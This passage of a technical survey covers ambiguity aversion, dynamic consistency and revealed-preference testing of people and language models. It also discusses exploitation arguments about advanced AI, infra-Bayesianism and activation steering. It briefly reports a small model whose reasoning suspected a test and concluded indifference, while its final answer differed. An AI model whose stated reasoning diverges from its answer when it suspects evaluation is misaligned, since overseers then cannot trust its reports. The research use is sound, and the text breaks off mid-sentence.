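The bettor's set of priors isn't rectangular for news about yellow. Some priors give "not yellow" a probability of 1, and some give black a probability of 0 given "not yellow", but no single prior does both, because red would then have a probability of 1. If we make the set rectangular by adding all the missing combinations, red's probability ranges from 1/9 to 1, although the bettor knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. Before any news, "black or yellow" is then worth 0 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/3. The bettor no longer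 reverses their preference after the news, but also no longer has Ellsberg's preference for "black or yellow".

The original set is already rectangular for news about whether the ball is red, because red has a probability of 1/3 in every prior and black's share of the remaining probability can be anything from 0 to 1. An observer who knows which news the system expects can check whether the recovered set is rectangular for that news. If it is, the observer can predict later choices by updating every prior. The system may still reverse its ranking if some other kind of news arrives.

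**Planning around later choices.** A system can also keep consequentialism, accept that its preferences will change, and plan for this. Economists call this consistent planning. In *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2011) characterizes it by the system's preferences over whole decision trees, which specify what the system will learn and what it can choose at each point.

These preferences can reveal the updating rule before any news arrives. Suppose we offer the bettor a package that pays the prize if the ball is yellow and otherwise lets them choose between a bet on black and a wheel with a 10 per cent chance of winning. A bettor who updates every prior expects to choose the wheel, and values the package at 0.1. A bettor with α = 1 expects to choose black, and values it at 2/3. By varying the wheel's chance of winning, we can find the point at which the bettor expects to switch,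 and so what black will be worth to them after the news.

The remaining option is to keep to the plan and give up consequentialism. In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff develop dynamically consistent updating rules for variational preferences, including maxmin, and for the smooth model. For example, our bettor could keep only the priors that give black a probability of at least 1/3, and so still prefer black after learning that the ball isn't yellow.

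Suppose instead that the original tickets had paid nothing on yellow. The bettor would have preferred red at the start, valuing it at 1/3 and black at 0, and would have to update differently to keep preferring it. The news and the remaining options are the same in both cases, but the bettor chooses black in one and red in the other. An observer can predict these later choices from the original plan, but can't interpret them without knowing what the tickets would have paid on yellow.

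A system's choices over time can provide evidence about which of these approaches it takes. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* (2021) uses a laboratory experiment to study which of the two properties people violate and whether they do so as part of a conscious plan.

### What inconsistency costs

A trader can profit from a bettor who updates every prior and doesn't plan ahead. Suppose the prize is worth 1 util and the bettor holds the ticket on "red or yellow". They will pay 0.1 utils to swap it for the ticket on "black or yellow". The trader then announces whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the bettor pays another 0.1 utils to swap back, and so holds the original ticket but is 0.2 utils poorer. If the ball is yellow, either ticket wins, and the bettor is 0.1 utils poorer. In every state, they would have done better by refusing to trade.

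A bettor who plans ahead would refuse the first swap, but the trader can make money from them in another way. Suppose the bettor holds the ticket on "black or yellow" and can swap it for the other ticket for free after the announcement. They know they would swap if the ball weren't yellow, and this lowers the value of their position from 2/3 to 1/3, so they would pay up to 1/3 of a util not to hear the announcement.

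Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that such consequences count against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. The bettor may avoid free information or be swayed by irrelevant sunk costs, depending on how they handle news, and most economists would consider either absurd. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that the "beliefs" in these models have little to do with what economists mean by beliefs, because the models lack a useful notion of updating. They explain Ellsberg's choices as a habit of wariness that people learn in everyday situations where someone can manipulate the odds, and wrongly apply in the laboratory.

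Siniscalchi replies that the bettor who pays to avoid the announcement is paying for commitment. If they could commit to keeping the ticket, it would be worth 2/3 with or without the announcement. On this view, the objection to dynamic inconsistency expresses a preference among models, which no fundamental principle of rationality requires other people to share. But Siniscalchi agrees that failing to plan ahead is irrational, because it can lead to choices that are worse in every state.

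This reply is a good defence of the bettor's rationality, but someone who gives up 0.1 utils to avoid hearing the announcement still does 0.1 utils worse in every state than someone who hears it and keeps the ticket anyway. The objection about updating matters to an observer whether or not the bettor is rational, because a recovered set of priors is of limited use if it predicts choices only until the next piece of news.

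### Whether AI systems will avoid exploitation

Some writers on AI have argued that this kind of loss will push advanced systems towards maximising expected utility. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) reconstructs the argument from three premises and rejects all of them.

The first premise is that anyone who violates an expected-utility axiom will accept a series of trades that leads to a sure loss. Bales finds arguments for this in the literature for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid even the smallest chance of some disaster, but this isn't a sure loss. Elliott Thornley disputes the argument for completeness as applied to AI, though Bales suspects it succeeds as a claim about behaviour.

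Of these axioms, maxmin agents violate only independence. Violating it can lose an agent money, as in the trades at the urn, but those trades don't work against every violator. A bettor who keeps to the original plan makes the first swap but refuses the second, and one whose prior set is rectangular for news about yellow never wants the first. The loss comes from combining ambiguity aversion with a particular way of handling news.

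The second premise is that advanced AI won't be exploitable, because developers and competition will remove weaknesses that make systems less capable. Bales points out that company boards survive fierce competition even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Exploitability also harms an agent only if someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. Such a person could often gain more by lying to the agent, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect it from lies.

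Meeting the axioms has disadvantages too, because it takes effort that could go into other abilities, and because exact expected-utility maximization is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. An AI that violates the axioms may also not want to design a successor that meets them. If it prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, a successor without the last preference might pay to swap *C* for *A*, even though the original AI prefers *C*. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation may push AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility, especially where they are likely to meet exploiters, but perhaps not very close.

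A system can also lose by learning slowly, even if no one exploits it. If a bettor's set of priors includes some on which a coin is certain always to land heads and others on which it is certain never to, the bettor's range of probabilities for heads is still 0 to 1 after 100 heads in a row. Peden and colleagues ran simulations with wide sets of priors that avoid this extreme. In each game, a player saw four tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and could then bet on the next. A standard Bayesian with a flat prior did at least as well overall as every player with a set of priors.

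In one example from Peden and colleagues, eight of nine tosses have landed heads, and a bet on heads that pays 1 costs 0.7. The Bayesian gives heads a probability of 0.82 and takes the bet. A player whose wide set gives heads probabilities from 0.08 to 0.98 bets on tails. This player puts three quarters of the weight on the best case, so the example doesn't show what a maxmin player would do. However, Peden and colleagues report that the disadvantage appears under every decision rule they tested. Narrower sets do better but represent less of the player's initial ignorance.

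The third premise in Bales's argument is that knowing an AI maximizes expected utility would help us predict it. This knowledge wouldn't help if the utility function could be anything. An agent that pays to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple may have cyclic preferences, or it may be maximizing expected utility but value each item differently at different times. To make a prediction, we need independent reasons to rule out most utility functions.

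### Infra-Bayesianism

The simulated coins suited the Bayesian because its prior covered every possible bias. An agent in the real world can't count on having the truth among its hypotheses. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy says this problem motivated infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents she developed with Alexander Appel. The world is far more complex than any hypothesis an agent can compute, and it contains the agent itself, which is too big to fit inside its own hypotheses. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning offers few guarantees when the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses.

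An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a closed, convex set of probability distributions, which describes some features of the world and leaves others open. For example, it might require every second bit in a sequence to be zero and leave the other bits unconstrained. The agent gives each hypothesis a weight, finds the lowest expected utility within each, and maximizes the weighted average of these minimums.

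We can always combine the weighted hypotheses into a single set of priors, so an observer can't recover them separately from static choices. Suppose an agent betting on Ellsberg's urn gives weight 1/2 to the hypothesis that black's probability is exactly 1/3, and weight 1/2 to the hypothesis that it could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The agent chooses as a maxmin bettor would if black's probability could be anything from 1/6 to 1/2.

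Updating every distribution in a set would make the agent dynamically inconsistent, as at the urn. Kosoy and Appel therefore generalized the sets. After learning that an event *E* has happened, the agent values an act *f* at

min over *p* in *C* of [ Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)) + *k*(*p*) ],

where the sum covers only the states in *E*, and *k*(*p*) is the expected utility that the agent's plan would have contributed from the other states. The probabilities aren't rescaled to add up to one, so they still reflect how likely each prior made the news.

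The bettor allows black any probability *b* from 0 to 2/3, so a ticket that also pays on yellow has *k* = 2/3 − *b*. After "not yellow", black is worth *b* + 2/3 − *b* = 2/3 under every prior, while red is worth 1/3 + 2/3 − *b*, which can be as low as 1/3. The bettor therefore keeps to the plan and chooses black. If the tickets had paid nothing on yellow, *k* would be 0 and the bettor would choose red. The rule violates consequentialism because the choice depends on what the tickets would have paid on yellow, even after yellow has been ruled out. The agent carries forward a mixture of belief and utility, and an observer who sees only the later choices can't separate the two without knowing what the agent would have received in the other states.

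Kosoy also uses the rule for problems in which something predicts the agent's behaviour. In one, a predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that is willing to pay gains $499,950 on average. An agent that sees heads and ignores the tails outcome refuses to pay, although before the toss it would have committed to paying.

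Appel and Kosoy (2025) study how quickly agents can learn with hypotheses of this kind in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. In each round, the agent chooses an action, observes an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A model assigns each action a convex set of distributions over outcomes. The actual distribution can be any member of that set, and can change between rounds, even in response to the agent's past actions. For example, a household robot might have precise probabilities for how its own arm moves but only a set of possible distributions for what people will do.

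A model's maximin value is the highest reward per round that an agent can guarantee if it knows the model. Regret over *T* rounds is *T* times this value minus the agent's expected total reward in the worst environment the model allows. A class of models is learnable if some algorithm keeps regret below a constant times *T* to a power less than 1, so that average regret per round goes to zero. Appel and Kosoy characterize which classes are learnable by how fast a coefficient shrinks. This coefficient measures how much reward an agent may have to give up when its observations barely distinguish between models.

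Their algorithm estimates outcomes with a simulated prediction market instead of the update rule above. Each model has a bettor that makes money if the model is true and the market's estimates conflict with it. A pessimistic bettor makes money if the market overestimates rewards. The bettors' total wealth is fixed, so none of them can profit indefinitely, and both kinds of error stay small.

When the agent moves between finitely many states, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, whereas the best earlier bound grew with the 2/3 power. Cutting the average regret per episode to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many episodes, rather than 1,000 times. This is evidence that an agent can violate independence and still learn competently. But the guarantee covers only the worst-case value, and the algorithm isn't computationally efficient. Appel and Kosoy leave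 open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the square-root rate in this setting.

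## Testing the axioms on finite data from people and language models

The theorems so far assume an observer who knows how a system ranks every pair of acts. A real experiment produces a finite list of choices, perhaps fifty, and some of them will be mistakes. We can still test whether any utility function fits the list and, if none does, measure how far the data are from fitting one. We also have to ask whether a good fit is evidence for the theory, because almost every theory fits a short enough list.

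### What a list of choices can establish

Economists often run these tests with budgets. Suppose a heads ticket pays £5 if a fair coin lands heads, and a tails ticket pays £5 if it lands tails. A bettor has £12 to spend on each of two days and can buy fractions of tickets.

| | Price of heads | Price of tails | Tickets bought | Cost of the other day's tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 2 heads, 5 tails | £9 |
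| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 5 heads, 2 tails | £9 |

On Monday the bettor could have bought Tuesday's tickets and had £3 left for more. If they maximize a utility function that rises with the number of tickets, Monday's bundle must be strictly better than Tuesday's. But on Tuesday they could have bought Monday's bundle for £9, so Tuesday's must also be strictly better than Monday's. These rankings contradict each other, so the bettor can't be maximizing any such function.

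Let *x*ₜ be the bundle that someone buys at prices *p*ₜ. Their choice reveals that they find *x*ₜ at least as good as another bundle *x*ₛ if they could have afforded *x*ₛ, which means *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ. It reveals a strict preference if *x*ₛ would have cost less than *x*ₜ. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids cycles of these comparisons in which at least one is strict. In the version of Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem given in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), a list of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, strictly increasing utility function makes every chosen bundle the best affordable one.

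Afriat's construction shows how much the data leave open. GARP holds exactly when we can find a number *U*ₜ and a positive number λₜ for each choice such that

*U*ₛ ≤ *U*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for all *s* and *t*.

The function *U*(*x*) = min over *t* of [*U*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x* − *x*ₜ)] then fits all the choices, because any bundle that was affordable at prices *p*ₜ has a utility of at most *U*ₜ. Many values of *U*ₜ and λₜ usually satisfy the inequalities, so the data don't determine a unique utility function. *U* is also concave because it is a minimum of linear functions, so *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (2025) states the theorem with a concave utility function. This means that no finite list of choices from ordinary budgets can show that a person's utility is not concave.

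One inconsistent choice is enough to violate GARP, so researchers usually measure how large the violations are. Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index is the largest share of every budget that we can keep while removing all the violations. In the example, each day's purchase costs less than the other day's budget until we cut both budgets from £12 to £9. The index is therefore 9/12, or 0.75, which we can interpret as the bettor wasting up to a quarter of their money through inconsistency.

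A score of 1 doesn't quite guarantee consistency, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out. Suppose the bettor had bought four tickets of each kind on Monday. Tuesday's bundle would still have cost only £9 on Monday, while Monday's would have cost exactly £12 on Tuesday, so the two choices violate GARP. But any cut to the budgets, however small, makes Monday's bundle unaffordable on Tuesday and breaks the cycle, so the score is 1.

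### Whether a random chooser would pass

Passing a test is evidence for a theory only if a system that doesn't follow the theory would probably fail. In 1987 Stephen Bronars suggested measuring this by simulating people who choose at random from each budget and counting how many fail.

In the ticket example, a bettor violates GARP only by buying fewer than four of the cheaper tickets on both days. Someone who picks a random point on the budget line each day buys fewer than four with probability 1/3 on each day, and so with probability 1/9 on both. Since they pass about 89 per cent of the time, we learn very little from a pass.

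A stricter theory adds that the bettor should treat heads and tails alike, because the coin is fair. Buying fewer of the cheaper tickets on any day is then a mistake, since swapping the quantities of heads and tails tickets would give the same odds for less money. A random chooser passes this test only 44 per cent of the time (2/3 × 2/3). At least as many people will always pass the looser theory's test, so we can't compare theories by their pass rates alone.

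The economist Reinhard Selten proposed correcting the share of people who pass by subtracting the share of all possible behaviour that the theory allows. Suppose 95 per cent of people pass the GARP test and 80 per cent pass the stricter one. GARP, which allows 89 per cent of possible behaviour, then scores 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. The stricter theory, which allows 44 per cent, scores 0.80 − 0.44 = 0.36, even though fewer people satisfy it.

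More choices make a test harder to pass by luck. If the observer offers each of the two budgets 25 times, a random chooser satisfies GARP less than once in 10,000 attempts. Real people will also fail more often, so studies with many choices report efficiency scores.

### Fifty choices under ambiguity

Dembo and colleagues use this approach to test expected utility and its rivals on data from a portfolio experiment that David Ahn and others published in 2014. Each of 154 people made 50 choices, dividing a budget among three assets at new, randomly drawn prices each time. Each asset paid out in a different one of three states. People knew that state 2 had probability 1/3, but for states 1 and 3 they knew only the total probability, 2/3. States 1, 2 and 3 correspond to the black, red and yellow balls in Ellsberg's urn.

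Two budgets are enough to produce Ellsberg's pattern. Suppose a participant has 30 units to spend and makes these choices.

| | Prices of black, red, yellow | Amounts bought |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 6, 1 |
| Budget 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 1, 6, 4 |

In budget 1, swapping the amounts of black and red would cost only 28. If black were at least as likely as red, the swap would give odds at least as good for less money, so the participant must think that black has a probability below 1/3. By the same argument, their choice in budget 2 means they think yellow also has a probability below 1/3. But the two probabilities must add up to 2/3, so no single prior explains the choices, even if we drop expected utility and require only that the participant prefers better odds of more money.

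The choices still satisfy GARP, because each portfolio would have cost 36 at the other budget's prices. They also fit maxmin expected utility, because each portfolio is optimal within its budget for someone who cares only about expected money and thinks black's probability could be anything from 2/9 to 4/9.

Dembo and colleagues calculate an efficiency score for each person under a series of increasingly strict requirements:

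- *Any utility function.* The choices satisfy GARP.
- *Multiple-prior bound.* The utility function also treats black and yellow alike, and it favours better odds as far as the known probabilities determine them. For example, it must rank 10 on black and yellow with nothing on red above 10 on red with nothing on the others.
- *Single prior.* The utility function treats all three colours alike, as if each had probability 1/3. It need not be an expected utility.
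- *Expected utility.* The participant maximizes expected utility with those probabilities.

They also test α-maxmin, which puts weight α on the worst case and weight 1 − α on the best case. This model is stricter than the multiple-prior bound and looser than expected utility, but neither stricter nor looser than the single-prior requirement. For a fixed α, the test reduces to finding utilities that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, so they can repeat it for many values of α and keep the best score.

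Only 20 people satisfied GARP exactly, one met the multiple-prior requirement, and nobody met the stricter two. But most people came close to GARP, with a median loss of 3.6 per cent of the budget. The efficiency score is more informative here than the number of violations, because cycles multiply quickly. The 95th percentile was about nine million for cycles but only 16 per cent for budget loss.

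The models differ much more in how many people they describe well. This table gives the percentage of people whose score is above each threshold.

| Model | Above 0.85 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 53.9 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| α-maxmin | 70.8 | 39.6 | 15.6 |
| Single prior | 66.2 | 44.8 | 22.1 |
| Better of α-maxmin and single prior | 74.0 | 50.0 | 23.4 |
| Multiple-prior bound | 83.1 | 68.2 | 38.3 |

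The "better of" row uses whichever of the two rival models fits each person better. α-maxmin did better for 43 per cent of people and the single prior for 45 per cent, with ties for the rest, so an observer who assumed the same model for everyone would misdescribe a large part of the group. One participant bought almost equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets in nearly every round, which protects against not knowing the split. They scored 0.66 under expected utility, 0.85 under α-maxmin and 0.93 under the multiple-prior bound.

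The 68.2 per cent is an upper limit on how well any model of this kind could do. The multiple-prior bound allows both ambiguity seeking and ambiguity aversion, along with many rules that nobody has proposed, so part of its advantage comes from being loose. To check how much, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who choose at random, subject to their choices coming within a set distance of fitting a single prior. At every level of single-prior score, real participants gained more from the looser requirement than simulated ones did. The real participants' departures from a single prior were therefore partly systematic, in a direction that multiple priors allow. The simulation doesn't settle whether α-maxmin's own advantage over expected utility reflects more than flexibility, since choosing α freely can raise the score but never lower it, even for someone who is just making errors.

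In an otherwise identical experiment, 168 other people knew that every state had probability 1/3. Their expected-utility scores were statistically indistinguishable from those in the ambiguous version, so ambiguity didn't make people fit expected utility noticeably worse overall. But the failures seemed to have different sources. With known odds, most of the shortfall came from inconsistency and from choosing worse odds of more money. With ambiguity, the gain from allowing multiple priors was larger than the remaining shortfall for 80 of the 154 people. Running the multiple-prior test on the known-odds data would also be useful, because any gain there couldn't be due to ambiguity.

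### Why the smooth model is missing

Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth model, in which a system averages a function φ of an act's expected utility over several probability models. Its predictions depend jointly on the utility function, φ and the weights on the probability models, none of which the observer sees. Even if we fix φ and the weights, the conditions on the unknown utilities are not linear, because φ applies to whole expected utilities, so the method used for α-maxmin doesn't work. A feasible test would have to assume particular formulas for φ and the weights, and its score would not be comparable with those of the other models.

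The smooth model can't exceed the multiple-prior bound if it treats black and yellow alike, so for the participant who balanced the two ambiguous assets, it could improve on α-maxmin by at most 0.08. But at the 0.9 threshold, the bound covers 18 per cent more of the sample than the better of the two rivals, and we can't tell from the data whether the smooth model would describe the additional people.

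Fifty choices also don't recover a set of priors. A good α-maxmin score doesn't separate α from the set of priors, for the reason given earlier, and finite data determine even their combination only within a range.

### Hedging through random payment

Paying people for every choice is expensive and changes their wealth during the experiment, so experimenters often pay for one choice drawn at random. Participants in the portfolio experiment knew they would be paid this way. The method can hide ambiguity aversion, because the random draw provides a hedge.

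We ask the maxmin bettor who gives black any probability from 1/6 to 1/2 to choose between a bet on black and a wheel with a 30 per cent chance of winning, and between a bet on yellow and the same wheel. In the worst case, each bet alone wins with probability 1/6, so the bettor should choose the wheel both times. But if a coin toss decides which choice we pay for, choosing both bets is the same hedge as tossing a coin to pick a colour. The chance of winning is then 1/3, which is better than 30 per cent, so the bettor chooses both ambiguous bets and looks like someone who thinks each colour has a probability of 1/3.

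This happens only if the bettor treats the whole experiment as one large act instead of judging each question separately. Many people seem to combine the questions like this. According to Dembo and colleagues, Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li found in 2022 that random payment roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion in an Ellsberg experiment, and that about half of ambiguity-averse participants combined the questions.

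Dembo and colleagues think the problem is much smaller in the portfolio experiment. Participants saw one budget at a time and didn't know the later prices, so they would have found it hard to coordinate their 50 choices to hedge. An experimenter could rule out hedging by asking each person a single question, but one choice per person can't violate GARP.

### Putting budgets to a language model

Language models are convenient subjects for these tests because a researcher can ask them thousands of questions cheaply. *Revealed Rationality* proposes giving a model a role, a list of prices and an income, and asking it to divide the income among goods. The researcher could vary the topic, from groceries to a retirement portfolio to hours of work, while keeping the role fixed within each batch of questions. The researcher can then apply the same GARP test used for people's choices, without having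 to decide which answers are correct.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that language models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and that the findings depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. The survey also raises the question of what counts as the decision-maker. Revealed-preference theory assumes one agent facing many budgets. If changing the prompt changes a model's preferences, then pooling its answers across prompts is like pooling the purchases of several people, whose combined choices can violate GARP even if each person's are consistent.

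Training doesn't guarantee consistency either. In the standard method, developers train a language model against a reward model, which scores every answer on a single scale fitted to human comparisons. Assuming a single scale is stronger than assuming GARP, but the assumption applies to the reward model, and the language model's own choices could still be inconsistent. Some newer methods don't assume a single scale, and the survey found no study that ran GARP tests on models trained with them.

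### Classic puzzles and unanimous answers

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave sixteen classic questions from the psychology of judgement and choice to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. They asked each model every question 100 times, with moderate randomness in its answers. The four benchmark models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B.

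All four models gave the ambiguity-averse answer to the two-urn version of Ellsberg's puzzle 100 times out of 100. One urn has a known even split of two colours and the other has an unknown split. For each colour, the models choose which urn to bet on. No single prior fits a strict preference for the known urn on both colours, just as none fits the usual choices in the 90-ball urn.

The models agreed much less on other questions about preferences. In one scenario, they received $1,000 and chose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In a second, they received $2,000 and chose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both scenarios. Like most people, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure option when the prompt described gains and the gamble when it described losses, in all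 100 runs. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both scenarios in all 100 runs. Whether the other three violated an expected-utility axiom depends on whether outcomes are defined by final wealth alone. If a loss of $500 counts as a different outcome from a gain of $500, even when final wealth is the same, the switch is consistent with the axioms.

Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but more correct answers to questions about probability and evidence. Most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were correct on each of the ten probability and evidence questions, while its predecessor's were mostly correct on two. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models imitate human preferences, while more data and computation help them with statistics.

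Bini and colleagues treat each of the 100 repetitions as a separate participant, but they all come from one model reading one prompt. The repetitions show that the answer is stable under sampling, but a different wording of the prompt might produce a different answer that is just as stable.

### Ambiguity aversion in reasoning models

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested smaller models, mainly Qwen3-4B but also Qwen3-8B and models from the Llama and Olmo families. Some of them can write out their reasoning before answering. Models followed the expected-utility axioms for known odds more closely when they reasoned first. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before choosing between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched sharply to the gamble when the gamble's expected value overtook the sum. Without reasoning, many models hardly responded to expected value, so there was no preference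 to infer.

The ambiguity test offered a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio, with the same prize for drawing red from either. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people usually do. At first sight, these models behave as the maxmin and variational theories describe, following expected utility when the odds are given and avoiding ambiguity otherwise.

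The ambiguity question is too weak to show this because only red wins. An expected-utility maximizer would also choose the known urn every time if it gave red a probability of 0.49 in the unknown urn, or if it had an even prior and broke ties in favour of the known urn. The observer also needs to offer bets on black, as Bini and colleagues did, and to make the unknown urn's prize slightly larger. If a model still prefers the known urn for both colours, it can't be breaking ties, and no single prior fits its choices.

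An even split between two urns does not by itself show that a system is indifferent between them. An Olmo model without reasoning chose each urn about equally often, so it seemed to be an exception, neutral towards ambiguity. Tak and colleagues found that it was mostly following the order in which the prompt listed the options. Because they had randomized that order, following it split the model's choices about evenly between the urns.

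### Changing a preference by steering

Tak and colleagues also tried to change the models' choices by inducing emotions. In one method, they prompted the model to act as if it felt a certain emotion. In the other, they used activation steering, which adds a vector associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity.

In people, sadness tends to reduce ambiguity aversion. Telling Qwen3-4B to be sad modestly increased its ambiguity aversion, but steering its activity towards sadness made it choose the known urn less often, especially when the prize was large. Steering also reduced ambiguity aversion in an Olmo model that reasons, but Qwen3-8B behaved erratically. In the gambles with known odds, telling Qwen3-4B to be afraid made it almost completely stop gambling, and telling it to be angry made it accept gambles with a lower expected value than the sure sum.

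Fitting a prior set or a utility function to these choices would give different results for the same model in each condition. Each fit therefore describes the model together with its prompt and any steering. It could still be a useful description of a deployed system whose prompt never changes, but it wouldn't predict the model's choices in other conditions.

The induced emotions also slightly reduced how often Qwen3-4B satisfied the axioms, and stronger steering reduced it more. So we can't treat the steered model as a perfectly consistent agent that merely has different preferences.

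Even without steering, Qwen3-4B states prices that would let a trader exploit it. For everyday items such as mugs and notebooks, its minimum selling price averages $5.17, but the most it would pay for the same items averages $7.89. A trader who bought an item from the model and sold it back at these prices would make $2.72 on average. People usually do the opposite and ask more for things they own than they would pay for them.

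### Measuring sensitivity to expected utility

Since no model is perfectly consistent, another approach is to estimate how closely its choices follow expected utility. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, assumes that a system chooses option *r* from a menu with probability

exp(κ·EU*ᵣ*) / Σⱼ exp(κ·EU*ⱼ*),

where EU*ᵣ* is the option's expected utility. If κ = 0, the system chooses at random. As κ grows, it becomes almost certain to choose the option with the highest expected utility. For example, if two options differ by 0.02 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, the better one wins about 90 per cent of the time at κ = 110 and 74 per cent at κ = 52.

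Helzner had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose insurance claims to investigate and choose among Ellsberg-style urn gambles. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random its output is. The table shows how much κ changed per unit of temperature.

| Model and task | Change in κ (median) | 90% interval | Probability that κ falls |
|---|---|---|---|
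| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o became less consistent at higher temperatures in both tasks. On the urns, its κ fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at 1.5. The results for Claude are inconclusive. Helzner calculates that the insurance experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

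The beliefs and utilities behind the choices were much harder to recover than κ. In theory, adding choices with known odds isolates the utility, as the roulette wheel does for Anscombe and Aumann. But in Helzner's simulations, replacing half of 50 uncertain choices with choices at known odds narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1 per cent. By contrast, doubling the uncertain choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in κ by 27 per cent. A realistic experiment can therefore leave a quantity almost unknown even if unlimited data would identify it.

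The method can't detect ambiguity aversion either, even though one of the tasks uses ambiguous urns. Suppose a language model avoids an urn because the urn is ambiguous. The fitted formula can describe this as a high κ and a pessimistic belief about that urn, or as a lower κ and more random choice. Helzner concludes that attitudes to ambiguity, distorted beliefs and noise can't be separated within this class of choice models. To separate them, an observer would need both a formula that includes an attitude to ambiguity and a set of acts that vary enough to identify it.

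It is also unclear which system the estimated κ describes. The language model first wrote an assessment of every claim or gamble, then chose on the basis of these assessments. Another program turned the assessments into lists of numbers, which the statistical model used to estimate beliefs. A fall in κ could come from worse assessments, worse choices or both, and the numbers might also omit distinctions that affected the language model's choices.

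### Prompts, pretend money and familiar puzzles

A prompt can supply the objective that the observer is trying to infer. In their tests of continuity and independence, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximize their monetary gain. A model that passes shows that it can follow this instruction consistently, but this is hardly any evidence of what it would pursue without it. Their later gambles did not specify a goal, and the reasoning models still tended to maximize expected money, so the instruction may not have made much difference in that setting.

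Asking for rationality had a smaller effect in Bini and colleagues' study, where telling models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by about 4 percentage points. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help on the three questions they tried it on. Adding a summary of known human biases, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points. Since even accurate advice can change answers this much, an estimate from one prompt needs to be checked against estimates from several others.

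The model doesn't receive any of the money in these experiments. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-4B wrote in one reasoning trace that it could not receive money and that the user might be testing whether it would recognize this. It concluded that it was "Indifferent", but then answered $30. If we recorded only the answer, we would infer an ordinary preference for more money, whereas we would infer indifference from the reasoning. This is a single example from a small model, so it doesn't tell us how often suspecting a test changes a choice, but it shows that the suspicion can arise even with a question this simple.

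Another problem with Ellsberg's puzzle is that the standard answer appears in many textbooks and articles. A model could choose the known urn because it has learned that people do, without applying any general rule about unknown probabilities. Bini and colleagues found unanimous answers, which we would expect in either case. Tak and colleagues altered some of their moral and social scenarios to make memorized answers less useful, but this also gave the models more room to interpret the scenarios differently, and the results became less stable.

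Randomly priced budgets avoid much of this difficulty, because no textbook contains the best portfolio for prices that a computer has just drawn. An ambiguity-averse model would have to show its aversion by balancing the two uncertain assets across many budgets. The observer could also describe the same budgets as crop insurance or spare parts and check whether the pattern of choices stays the same. A model that had memorised the usual answer to Ellsberg's urn problem but had no general aversion to ambiguity would probably fail that check.

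## Recovering rewards and world models from an agent's policy

Every test so far used separate choices, such as one budget or one urn at a time. Robots and software agents act in sequence, and each action changes what they can do next. They take some actions only to bring about later results, so an observer can't infer how much an agent values an action itself just from seeing the agent take it.

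In the standard model, an agent in situation *s* takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) and moves to a new situation *s*′. The dynamics give the probability of each new situation. The agent multiplies rewards by a discount factor β for every step it has to wait. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. (Researchers call these situations "states", but they aren't the states of the earlier theorems.)

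Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward from the policy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that economists have long used the same model under the name "dynamic discrete choice". The economists explain variation in an agent's actions by random shocks to its payoffs, while computer scientists assume that the agent values some randomness for its own sake. Both assumptions give

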